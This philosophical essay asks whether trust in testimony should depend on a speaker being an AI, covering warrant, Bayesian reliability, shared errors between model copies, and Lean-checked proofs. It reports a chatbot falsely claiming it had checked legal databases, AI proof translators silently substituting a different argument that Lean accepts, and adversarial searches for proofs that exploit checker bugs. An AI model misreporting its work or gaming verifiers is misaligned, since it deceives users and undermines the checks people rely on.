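# Should a Listener's Trust Depend on Whether the Speaker Is an AI?

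## Testimony, warrant and three ways a speaker's nature could matter

In philosophy, testimony means telling people something in a way that lets them learn it from being told. A stranger who gives directions is testifying, and so is a textbook author or a friend who mentions that the bakery has closed. The epistemology of testimony, which studies the knowledge people gain this way, developed around human speakers. Many people now ask AI systems their questions instead and believe the answers, so philosophers have begun to ask whether the same true sentence gives a listener less reason for belief, or a different kind of reason, when it comes from an AI. They also ask whether she has grounds for complaint if someone hides from her what the speaker was.

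Even careful people have to rely on what others tell them. Almost everyone who knows that blood circulates, or where Australia lies, knows it because someone said or wrote it. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's remark that "Jones told me" can answer "How do you know that?" just as properly as "I saw it". Jonathan Adler, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), points out that listeners can seldom test a speaker's reliability or sincerity during an ordinary conversation. A listener who asks Bill whether Alice is usually right must also take Bill's word for it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers accept that people get knowledge from testimony, but disagree about how and when.

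### What a listener needs before she may believe

That argument is about warrant, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold and, if the belief is true and nothing goes wrong, makes it knowledge. Someone who guesses that it is raining and happens to be right has a true belief without warrant. Looking out of the window would supply the warrant. A defeater is a reason that cancels or weakens a belief's warrant. A traveller who believes a stranger's directions, and then learns that the stranger arrived in town that morning, has acquired a defeater, even if the directions are correct.

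Reductionists hold that warrant from testimony reduces to warrant from other sources, such as the listener's own perception and memory. She therefore needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, and that evidence must ultimately come from those other sources. The usual starting point is *Of Miracles*, a 1748 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume called reasoning from testimony "necessary to human life", but held that we trust it only because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. Confidence should therefore follow the record, so that a hundred cases against one leave a person fairly sure, while a hundred against fifty leave her in doubt. Hume attributed the good record to a tolerable memory, a common inclination to truth, and shame at being caught in a falsehood, qualities he thought we know of only through experience. Whether Hume was himself a reductionist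 is open to dispute. The position still carries his name, but O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, argues from Hume's remarks on historical testimony that he was not.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, a later edition of his writings, based trust in testimony on human nature instead of testimony's past record. He thought speakers have a natural tendency to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and listeners have a matching tendency to believe what they hear, which he called the principle of credulity. Even the greatest liars, he thought, speak truth a hundred times for every lie. Part of his evidence for credulity was that children believe others most readily, and experience teaches them where to limit that belief. If the belief came from reasoning and experience, he argued, it would be weakest in infants and grow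 with age. Reid added that without this tendency, most people could not find reasons for believing "the thousandth part" of what they hear.

Modern non-reductionists turn Reid's psychology into the rule that a listener is warranted in believing what a speaker says unless she has reason for doubt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, formulates the two views, reductionists and non-reductionists agree that an unanswered defeater removes the listener's warrant. They disagree over whether she also needs positive evidence.

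Each camp faces difficult cases. A three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable, yet she seems to learn from them all day. A visitor to a new country asks a passer-by where his hotel is and is told that it is three blocks down the road. He seems reasonable in believing this, though he knows almost nothing about the passer-by. Reductionists can reply that the visitor has more evidence than he notices. Adler lists some of it: people rarely have a motive to lie about such things, they care about their reputations, and a listener would catch a wildly implausible answer. This reply works well for adults but much less well for the three-year-old, so some reductionists exempt young children from the requirement for independent evidence.

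The philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenges the non-reductionists by imagining someone who sees beings from another planet drop a notebook. It is written in what looks like English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the beings' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but she also has no idea whether these beings keep honest diaries, write fiction or use the words as we do. If believing the report would be foolish, then having no reason to doubt it is not enough to justify belief. Lackey proposes a compromise in which the listener needs only enough evidence to make belief not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable.

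A chatbot's answer resembles the notebook in that no human composed it, but the comparison is limited because people have a great deal of experience with chatbots and none with the notebook's owners. The case still shows how much a listener normally assumes about a speaker just from taking the speaker to be human. Whether default belief extends to machines is a separate dispute.

### Reliance and trust, assertion and telling

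Believing another person can involve trust as well as warrant. Philosophers distinguish reliance, which is acting or believing on the expectation that something will work, from trust, which is reliance on someone that also holds them to account. In Katherine Hawley's example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, one colleague always brings too much lunch and another gets used to eating what is left. If nothing is left one day, the second colleague may be disappointed but has no grievance, because nobody promised anything. But if the two regularly eat together, talk over the next day's meal, and one says how much she is looking forward to it, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if the other brings nothing. Hawley concludes that a commitment separates trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier had located the difference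 in the goodwill of the person trusted, and on either account someone can rely on a chair and be disappointed by it, but not betrayed.

Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", so her account does not limit trust to individual human beings. She thought an agent must have a will, in a sense broad enough to include firms and government bodies. A language model may or may not qualify as an agent, but the company that runs one more plausibly does.

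A second distinction is between asserting and telling. To assert is to put a claim forward as true, whether or not one addresses anybody. To tell is to assert something to an addressee and invite that person to take one's word for it. If a man on a park bench says to his friend that the ice cream shop is open, and a woman behind them overhears, he has asserted it in the hearing of both but told only his friend. On Edward Hinchman's definition, which the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, a speaker who tells intends to give the addressee a reason to believe, intends the addressee to recognise this, and intends the reason to become available through that recognition. Defenders of the assurance view build on this account of telling. They hold that a speaker gives a reason to believe by taking responsibility for the truth of what she tells.

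Asserting something or telling it to someone is different from giving them evidence. Adler uses Kant's example of a man who packs a suitcase in front of someone to make her think he is leaving. The man gives her misleading evidence but asserts nothing. If he had said "I am leaving town", he would have taken on responsibility for its truth.

### Why a chatbot raises the question and a thermometer does not

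A language model is an AI system trained to produce text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as a program that continues a piece of writing, using statistical patterns from a vast body of human language. Given the words "Once upon a time", it assigns a very high probability to "there" as the next word. The program then picks a word according to these probabilities and repeats the step to produce sentences and whole answers. It continues conversations well because its training text contains so much dialogue. A chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further for conversation. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traces how models come to describe themselves: a small, selected set of example dialogues makes first-person AI language the default, and a later stage, which adjusts the model towards preferred answers, suppresses some of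 the alternatives. In this sense, the "I" in a chatbot's reply is partly a result of its developers' choices.

People also learn from thermometers, without wondering whether thermometers testify. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, contrasts thermometers with chatbots using the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, whom one engages as a speaker, and a mere source of information. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest, but with a chatbot they object, ask for reasons, accept retractions and lose patience with evasive answers. Petruzella bases this description on introspection, product design and familiar behaviour, and does not present it as formal social science. It also leaves open whether people are right to treat chatbots this way. Chatbots are new in that their output can concern almost anything and comes in the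 same sentences people use to vouch for something, whereas a thermometer reading gives one quantity in a distinct form that nobody mistakes for a person's word.

According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text inherits the artifacts of testimonial practice but not the standing of a testifier, since it is not a speaker who assumes responsibility in the exchange. Whether its output counts as testimony then depends on the definition. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, observes that AI systems can act much like human experts and advisers, while most of the concepts for discussing such sources assume a human being. Lackey's definition, which predates today's chatbots, separates testimony on the speaker's side, which requires an intention to convey information, from testimony on the hearer's side, which requires only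 that the hearer reasonably take the words as conveying it. A chatbot's answer could therefore be testimony in the hearer's sense even if there is no intention behind it. Whatever the output is called, the listener still has to decide what to believe.

### The pharmacist and the chatbot

A patient who already takes one medicine has just received a prescription for another. She asks on her pharmacy's website whether she can take the two together, and she gets a true answer, "Yes, these two are safe to take together." In one version, a pharmacist wrote the answer. In a second, a chatbot wrote it and was labeled as a chatbot. In a third, a chatbot wrote it under the name of a pharmacist who never saw the message. The wording is identical in all three versions, and each time the patient believes the answer and comes to no harm.

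Something about the speaker that a listener cannot detect may affect what she gets from a true sentence. A pair of cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, both with human speakers, illustrates this. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and he tells her that Barney spent the day at a conference. In one case Fred knows this. In the other he makes it up, for reasons of his own and quite out of character, and it happens to be true. Wilma hears the same words and has equally good reason to believe them in both cases, yet most people would say she gains knowledge only in the first. Whether being an AI is such a feature is a separate question, which for the patient divides into three.

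One question is whether the fact that a chatbot produced the answer is evidence about how likely the answer is to be true. This is an empirical question, and the result may favour either chatbots or human speakers. It may also differ between chatbots, or between common and rare medicines. A reductionist has to consider accuracy from the start because, on that view, the patient's warrant depends on her evidence that the speaker is reliable. For a non-reductionist, accuracy matters chiefly as a possible defeater: if chatbots often got drug interactions wrong, learning that a chatbot had answered would give the patient a reason to doubt the answer.

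If the pharmacist and the chatbot are each right in 990 of every 1,000 such answers, does the pharmacist's patient still have a kind of warrant that the chatbot's patient lacks? Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, would say yes. They argue that asserting something is an action, that giving reasons in discourse requires moral agency, and that if machines cannot be held responsible for what they do, they cannot be held to account for the worth of their outputs either. Someone who thinks warrant depends only on reliability would say that both patients have the same warrant. A third possibility is that the labelled chatbot might give the patient the kind of warrant an instrument gives, as strong as the pharmacist's but from a different source, much as a person can know the time equally well from a clock or from a neighbour.

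The remaining question is whether whoever set up the chatbot wronged the patient by hiding what it was, and it concerns only the version with the false name. She got a true answer and nothing bad followed, but a person can have a moral complaint even after being told the truth. An article in The Conversation, written when ChatGPT was new, gives the example of someone who correctly says that it is raining but was only guessing. The listener, who trusted the speaker, may still feel let down. The message to the patient hides that it came from a machine and also borrows a particular person's name. A human trainee who signed as the pharmacist would have borrowed the name without hiding a machine, so showing that the false name was wrong does not by itself show that hiding an AI is wrong.

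These questions can have different answers. If the chatbot and the pharmacist have equally good records, and warrant depends only on reliability, the patient's belief is as well supported as it would have been had the pharmacist written the message. She may still object that the pharmacy deceived her about whom she was consulting. If the labelled chatbot is less accurate than the pharmacist, the speaker's nature matters a good deal to what she should believe, but nobody has hidden anything from her. One could also hold that answerability changes the kind of warrant even when the records are equal. The two patients would then differ in what supports their beliefs, although neither would run a greater risk of error. If the chatbot is more accurate than the pharmacist, the false name would, if anything, leave the patient less confident than she ought to be, and she could still have been wronged.

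Still, the questions are not entirely separate. A patient who reasons as reductionists recommend might think that the pharmacist said the medicines are safe together, pharmacists are usually right about such things, and so the medicines are safe together. If a chatbot gave the answer under a pharmacist's name, her conclusion is true, but her first premise is false and the track record she relies on is not the chatbot's. If chatbots and pharmacists differ in accuracy, hiding the chatbot deprives her of evidence she needs to judge the answer, which gives her one clear ground for complaint. If they are equally accurate, any complaint has to rest on something other than the risk of error.

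## The argument that only reliability counts

If the pharmacist and the chatbot have equally good records on drug interactions, and the patient knows it, it is hard to see why she should believe the chatbot's answer any less firmly. That thought belongs to reliabilism, the view, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief has warrant when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Applied to testimony, it gives this argument:

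1. How much warrant a listener gets from being told something depends on how well the speaker's words track the truth, that is, on how much likelier the speaker is to say it if it is true than if it is false.
2. The speaker's other features, such as honesty, training or being human, affect that warrant only by affecting how well the words track the truth, or by being signs of it.
3. A listener who knows the speaker's track record on questions of this kind already has everything those signs could tell her.
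4. So once she knows the record, it makes no difference to her warrant whether the speaker is a human being or an AI.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply the reliabilist view to AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They hold that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth or intending anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

Philosophers who think that a listener can get knowledge only from a speaker who has it, or that a speaker's giving her word is itself a reason to believe her, will reject the argument from the start. But even a listener who cares only about accuracy has to ask what she can infer from a track record, and the third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks.

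### The calculation

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the first premise exact. It is simplest in odds. Someone who thinks a claim three times as likely to be true as false has odds of 3 to 1 on it, which is a probability of 75%. When a source says that p, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance that the source says p if p is true ÷ chance that the source says p if p is false)

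Statisticians call the quantity in brackets the likelihood ratio. Goldman used the same theorem to model testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he built on an earlier analysis of evidence in legal settings.

Suppose the patient has no idea whether her two medicines are safe together, so her odds are 1 to 1. She consults a source that answers "safe" for 90% of safe pairs and 10% of dangerous ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If it answers "safe", her odds rise to 9 to 1, and she should be 90% confident that the pair is safe. If she had first read a worrying leaflet and started at 1 to 9, the same answer would have brought her only to even odds. In this calculation, her confidence depends only on her starting odds and how well the source distinguishes safe pairs from dangerous ones, so it makes no difference whether the source is a person.

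Two equally accurate sources can have different likelihood ratios, so their answers can give a patient very different amounts of warrant. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 pairs patients ask about are safe. A chatbot that always answered "safe" would be right 99% of the time, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, and its answer would give the patient no evidence about whether her pair was safe. A pharmacist who was right about 99% of the safe pairs and 99% of the dangerous ones would be just as accurate but have a likelihood ratio of 99. The patient therefore needs to know how accurate each source is on the dangerous pairs in particular.

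The third premise relies on the idea of screening off. A falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more from the barometer, because the pressure screens off the reading. Similarly, if the record screens off the speaker's nature, then once a listener knows that the source said p and has this record, learning that the source is an AI doesn't change the probability of p. The fact that a speaker is human would then be useful evidence only to a listener who doesn't know the record.

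It is unclear whether anyone has such a record for a chatbot. In *On trusting chatbots*, first submitted in 2023, the philosopher P.D. Magnus argues that a single percentage would make no sense. Gemini's accuracy can't be inferred from ChatGPT's, developers alter chatbots between conversations, and a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and wording of the question. This seems too pessimistic about narrow tasks, where a tester can ask a pharmacist and one fixed version of a model the same thousand drug questions, but it is fair about most of what people ask. When the record is thin or out of date, the listener has to rely on what she knows about that type of source, so the fact that the source is a language model is again evidence of how reliable it is.

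### Second opinions and shared errors

A patient who wants to be surer can ask a second source. If it also has a likelihood ratio of 9 and is independent of the first, she multiplies the odds by 9 again, which gives 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. Independence here means that, whatever the truth is, an error by one source doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong.

If the two sources are instead copies of one model and share every error, the second will say "safe" whenever the first does, whether or not the medicines are safe. The second answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the patient stays at 9 to 1, or 90%. Ten such copies would also leave her at 90%, whereas ten independent sources in agreement would bring her to about 3.5 billion to 1. Real pairs of sources will mostly fall in between. If the second source repeats the first one's answer half the time and otherwise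 answers independently, their agreement brings her to about 15.5 to 1, or 94%.

Every source in these examples has the same individual record, so a listener could know each record perfectly and still not know whether to be 90% or 98.8% confident. She would also need to know how often the sources are wrong on the same questions. Hardly anyone has that information, but learning that both answers came from one model is a good substitute. The speaker's nature can therefore matter to a listener who cares only about reliability.

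People share errors as well. Two pharmacists who learned from the same faulty table will give the same wrong answer. But they will usually have trained in different places and met different patients, whereas copies of a model have the same training. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves a reader little better off than asking once. He offers no measurement of how many errors chatbots share. His claim looks about right for copies of one model, but "little better" may be too strong for models built by separate companies.

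This also matters in the case of the chatbot that answered under a pharmacist's name. Suppose the patient puts the same question to a chatbot at home, and it happens to run on the pharmacy's model. She thinks a person and a machine have agreed, so she is 98.8% confident when the evidence supports something nearer 90%. The false name has misled her about how much she knows, even though each answer was as reliable as she supposed.

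### Whether default belief extends to machines

Often the listener has no record to work from. Non-reductionists say that she may still believe what she hears unless she has reason for doubt. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Under his 1993 Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that is presented to her as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. By entitlement, Burge means a kind of warrant that a believer can have without being able to cite her reasons. A review of *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that, on Burge's account, she need not even have the concepts of evidence or of a reason.

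Burge's argument for the principle depends on where the words come from, although the principle itself does not mention a speaker. He reasons that a message that makes sense presupposes rational abilities somewhere behind it, so on the face of it, it comes from a rational source. Because reason is a guide to truth, the listener may take the message at face value until something counts against it. In Burge's words, "intelligible affirmation is the face of reason". *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates two default entitlements in this account, one to rely on one's own understanding of the message and one to rely on the rationality of its source. A reader understands a chatbot's sentence in the same way as anyone else's, so any difficulty about machines concerns the second entitlement.

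Burge himself considered machines in a 1998 paper, *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, one of several he wrote on beliefs that people form by understanding what others tell them. Proof programs suit the argument well because people designed them to follow rules of reasoning. There is reason behind the output even if the program has none of its own, and Burge's phrase "a rational source or resource of reason" seems to allow for this.

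Language models are a harder case, because nobody wrote rules of reasoning into them, and they produce intelligible sentences just as fluently when the content is wrong. One could reply that reasoning people wrote the text they learned from, or that a model able to solve hard problems has rational abilities of its own, and either reply may be correct. But inferring a rational source from an intelligible sentence was safe only while all such sentences came from reasoners or from devices they had programmed in detail. The inference now needs evidence about the machine, so trust based on it is no longer the default Burge argued for, which requires no such evidence.

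The default would also give a listener little support, because Burge's entitlement is easily defeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stranger who offers driving directions in the same accent as another stranger whose directions were recently wrong. Accent is a very weak sign of reliability, but a listener with nothing else to go on could not dismiss it. Almost everyone who uses chatbots has heard of one inventing something, which is already a reason for doubt. The strength of that reason depends on what the chatbots have in common. An earlier false answer from the same model bears directly on the current one, but if the two chatbots share only the fact that they are AI, the inference is closer to distrusting a speaker because of an accent.

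Elizabeth Fricker rejects default belief for human speakers too. She is willing to presume that a speaker is sincere, but not that he is reliable, and she calls the opposing rule "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". On her view, a listener must always monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Critics have questioned how much work this involves. If monitoring only means that the listener would notice any signs of untrustworthiness that appeared, defenders of default belief can agree, and little dispute remains. If it means making a special effort each time, listeners are seldom able to do it.

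Chatbots revive the dispute because their wrong answers may read exactly like their right ones. Someone who asks a passer-by for directions will notice hesitation, a vague answer or a tourist's map, so she can satisfy the undemanding version of Fricker's rule without trying. With a chatbot, even an alert listener may have no such signs to pick up, and she would then satisfy the rule for default belief but fail Fricker's. For someone who cares about reliability, this counts in Fricker's favour, since a default is only as good as the listener's chance of catching the exceptions.

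Burge defends default entitlement, but he also thinks perceptual warrant requires reliability in normal circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* summarises his argument from 2020 that beliefs formed in an unreliable way would not be knowledge. If testimony is similar, Burge and Fricker can agree that a source must be reliable and disagree only about whether the listener needs evidence that it is.

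### Five ways of checking a source

Magnus discusses five methods that people commonly use to judge unfamiliar sources, especially online, and argues that none of them works well on chatbots. He was writing about the models of 2023, chiefly a version of ChatGPT that could not look anything up. Most chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find, which helps with some of the difficulties he describes more than others.

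People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus says a chatbot cannot be one, because it represents only how people talk and has no separate representation of what they are talking about. He considers a counterexample in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a general chatbot's representation of the game would be embedded in its representation of everything anyone has said, including about Shakespeare's play. He also gives the example of two lawyers fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that it had checked the legal databases, which it could not do.

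A chatbot with a search tool can consult the database, so that failure need not recur. If only reliability counts, the deeper claim that a machine with no concern for truth cannot be an authority does not follow from the reasons Magnus gives. Such a machine might still be right nearly every time, as a good calculator is.

People also often use style to judge whether to trust a speaker. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics along the way. A language model is trained directly to produce text of the right kind, so its fluency is no longer a sign of knowledge. Adding search doesn't change this and may mislead people in a new way, since an answer with links looks like the work of someone who has read them. References have become a weaker sign in human-signed work too. According to a round-up in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Maxim Topaz of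 Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

A reader can also ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus accepts this as a way to reject absurd answers. He asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who doesn't know the thesis can see that this is wrong, because the names don't match. But Magnus denies that plausibility can count in favour of a chatbot's answer, arguing that a chatbot does not distinguish assertions from guesses.

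The same example undermines what he calls calibration, which is testing a source on what a reader already knows and then trusting it on the rest. This is sensible with an ordinary source, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT gave good answers about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and bad ones about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers. A model that searches could find those papers, but its reliability may still fall sharply where little has been written, which is also where a reader is least able to notice the drop.

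The last method, sampling, is to believe only what several sources agree on, but the shared errors already described make it less reliable. Search helps most here, because a linked page that a person wrote before anyone asked the question does not share the chatbot's errors in reading or summarising. A reader therefore gets something close to an independent check, but only if she opens the page. Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and his team asked ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-4o model, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, five answers referred to retracted papers and only three advised caution. The papers were real and links to them would have worked, but a reader who stopped at the answer would not have learned that the journals had retracted them.

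Magnus concludes that a person should trust a chatbot only if she has a reason she can explain clearly. He does not claim to have proved that chatbots deserve no trust. When a chatbot cites sources, its reader now often has such a reason, namely that she followed the citation and it supported the answer. But then much of her warrant for believing the answer comes from the cited page, and the chatbot has helped her as a good librarian would, by directing her to a source.

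In *Credible LLMs*, a talk on work in progress, Löschke (2025) argues that people should judge language models by their credibility instead of by trustworthiness alone. A trustworthy adviser is reliable and cares about the person she advises, but a model cannot care about anyone. A credible adviser knows the subject and aims at the truth. Since models don't have that aim either, Löschke looks for its equivalent in how they behave. He says they should not nudge people or merely tell them what they want to hear, and should make clear where their competence ends.

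He presents this as more than reliability. A climber who must get down a mountain before dark may rely on an old rope, but the rope gives her no reasons, whereas advice does. The example doesn't prove enough, because a rope carries no information about anything else, while a thermometer does, and its reading is a reason to put on a coat. His conditions also look much like reliability, properly measured. An adviser who says "safe" whenever the patient hopes to hear it has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that patient, however often her hopes turn out to be justified. An adviser who admits the limits of his knowledge tells her which of his track records applies.

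Löschke is more persuasive about how a listener should use the answer. He thinks that she should add an AI's advice to the rest of her evidence and weigh it all together, chiefly because this keeps people in control of their decisions. Some philosophers think instead that an expert's word should replace a layperson's own reasons altogether. The odds calculation follows Löschke's approach, since it starts from what the listener already believes, but it counts the same evidence twice if the chatbot based its answer on a leaflet she has already read.

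### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics a listener can sometimes stop relying on the speaker altogether. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs as code, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, eases what it calls a "trust bottleneck". No mathematician can personally verify every result she builds on, and Lean lets people who have never met rely on one another's work. If the kernel almost never accepts a bad proof, its acceptance has such a large likelihood ratio that facts about the author could add little. In the original argument's terms, the check screens off the author, so a proof that passes deserves as much trust from a known liar as from a Fields medallist.

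In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, a mixture of checked and unchecked work that reported progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The three failures were therefore not independent. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted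 in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

Three withdrawals within a day are weak evidence of how many of the unchecked papers are wrong, but they show that a reader has to judge the two groups differently. She can run the checker on a paper with code, but for one without code she has to weigh the model's record, the difficulty of the problem and the number of experts who have read the argument.

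She still has to know what the checker has checked. Xena gives the example of two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean would accept the statement but not a proof of it. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. For very large theorems, even reading the statement takes a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's writer had met nobody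 who claimed to have checked them all.

A checked proof also may not show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI asked to translate a written proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it may substitute a different argument that works without saying so. They found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. The Lean code still proves the theorem it states, so a reader can know that the theorem is true without trusting the author. But a reader who wants to learn from the prose why it is true still depends on whoever wrote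 it.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, a separately written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the proof exploited both. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel bug an hour after receiving the report that isolated it.

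De Moura, who created Lean, takes the episode to show that a second checker still helps, since it took two distinct bugs to get a false proof through. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is unimpressed and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had passed. If errors arise by accident, the arithmetic of independent sources supports de Moura, since two checkers that each wrongly passed one bad proof in a thousand would together pass one in a million. But that figure does not apply when a person or an AI has searched for a false proof that gets past both checkers, and unrelated bugs protect much less well against such a search than against accidental errors.

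Lean's developers have responded with more and better checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own consistency, and con-ron, a version written in another programming language and so unlikely to share any remaining bugs in con-leche's compiler. Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche and the consistency proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it. AIs had written both the proof and the checker, but nobody needed to take either one's word. The patient with two medicines has no such checker, so she still needs to know how often her source is wrong and whether her second opinion would be wrong in the same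 places.

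## Whether knowledge can come from a speaker who has none

Some philosophers accept the transmission principle, which holds that a listener can know something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, quote Robert Audi, "I cannot (testimonially) give you knowledge that p without knowing that p". On this view, if a chatbot has no knowledge, a patient cannot learn from its word that her two medicines are safe together, even if she knows exactly how often it is wrong about drug interactions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main motives for the principle is a comparison with memory, since a person cannot know something today by remembering it if she never knew it before.

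Applied to AI speakers, the principle gives a short argument:

1. A listener can come to know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.
2. A language model knows nothing.
3. So nobody can come to know anything from a language model's testimony.

The usual argument for the second premise is that knowing something requires believing it, and models have no beliefs. Philosophers dispute this, but the first premise is doubtful even for human speakers. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out only knowledge by testimony. People learn the temperature from thermometers, which know nothing, so the patient might still learn from the chatbot that her medicines are safe.

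### Speakers who do not believe what they say

A speaker who lacks knowledge is a counterexample to the principle only if she understands the claim and puts it forward herself. Carter and Nickel imagine Rupert, who has laryngitis and a faulty internet connection. His eight-year-old son Ian phones the provider and repeats the instructions to his father without understanding them, and Rupert repairs the connection. Defenders of transmission can reply that Ian works like an answering machine, and that the testimony comes from the call centre.

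Jennifer Lackey's best-known example is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella has believed in creationism since early childhood, so she thinks the theory of evolution is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that she holds her view on faith. She also thinks that teachers have a duty to present whatever the evidence best supports, and that she shouldn't impose her religion on her pupils. She therefore prepares her lesson from reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her. Stella does not believe this herself, so she does not know it, yet her pupils seem to have learned it just as they would have from a teacher who believed it.

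After a head injury, Lackey's other speaker, Bertha, lies in a very consistent pattern about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon then makes a second lesion in her brain, which causes her to misidentify the animals just as consistently. When a deer goes by, Bertha believes it is a horse and, meaning to deceive, says it was a deer. Her mistakes and her lies cancel out, so what she says about animals is nearly always true. Lackey thinks a neighbour who believes Bertha can learn from her that there are deer in the woods.

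Lackey concludes from such cases that people learn from a speaker's words, and that the words need only be reliable. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of her 2008 book, contrasts this "statement view" with the more common "belief view", on which words merely express a speaker's private beliefs. Stella's case supports the statement view more strongly, because she chooses her words carefully to match the evidence. Bertha doesn't care whether her reports are true, so a defender of transmission could say that her neighbour is using her as a deer detector without realising it. But if models have no beliefs, Bertha is in one way the closer comparison. Her statements are reliable because somebody else adjusted the process that produces them, as developers adjust a chatbot, and not because of her own judgement.

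A speaker's knowledge may not be enough, either. In another of Lackey's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin, who knows he is moving to Brooklyn, tells Quinn so. Quinn arguably does not come to know it, because he would have believed Kevin even with ample evidence that Kevin was lying. Likewise, a patient who would accept any answer signed by a pharmacist might not gain knowledge even from a pharmacist who knows the answer.

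### Looking for the knowledge further back

Paul Faulkner grants that Stella refutes the principle as Audi states it, and replaces it with a weaker one, which requires only that somebody earlier in the chain of testimony knew. On this view, Stella's pupils get their knowledge from the biologists whose work reached her through books. In the strictest version of the principle, the person at the start of the chain must have known the claim other than by testimony.

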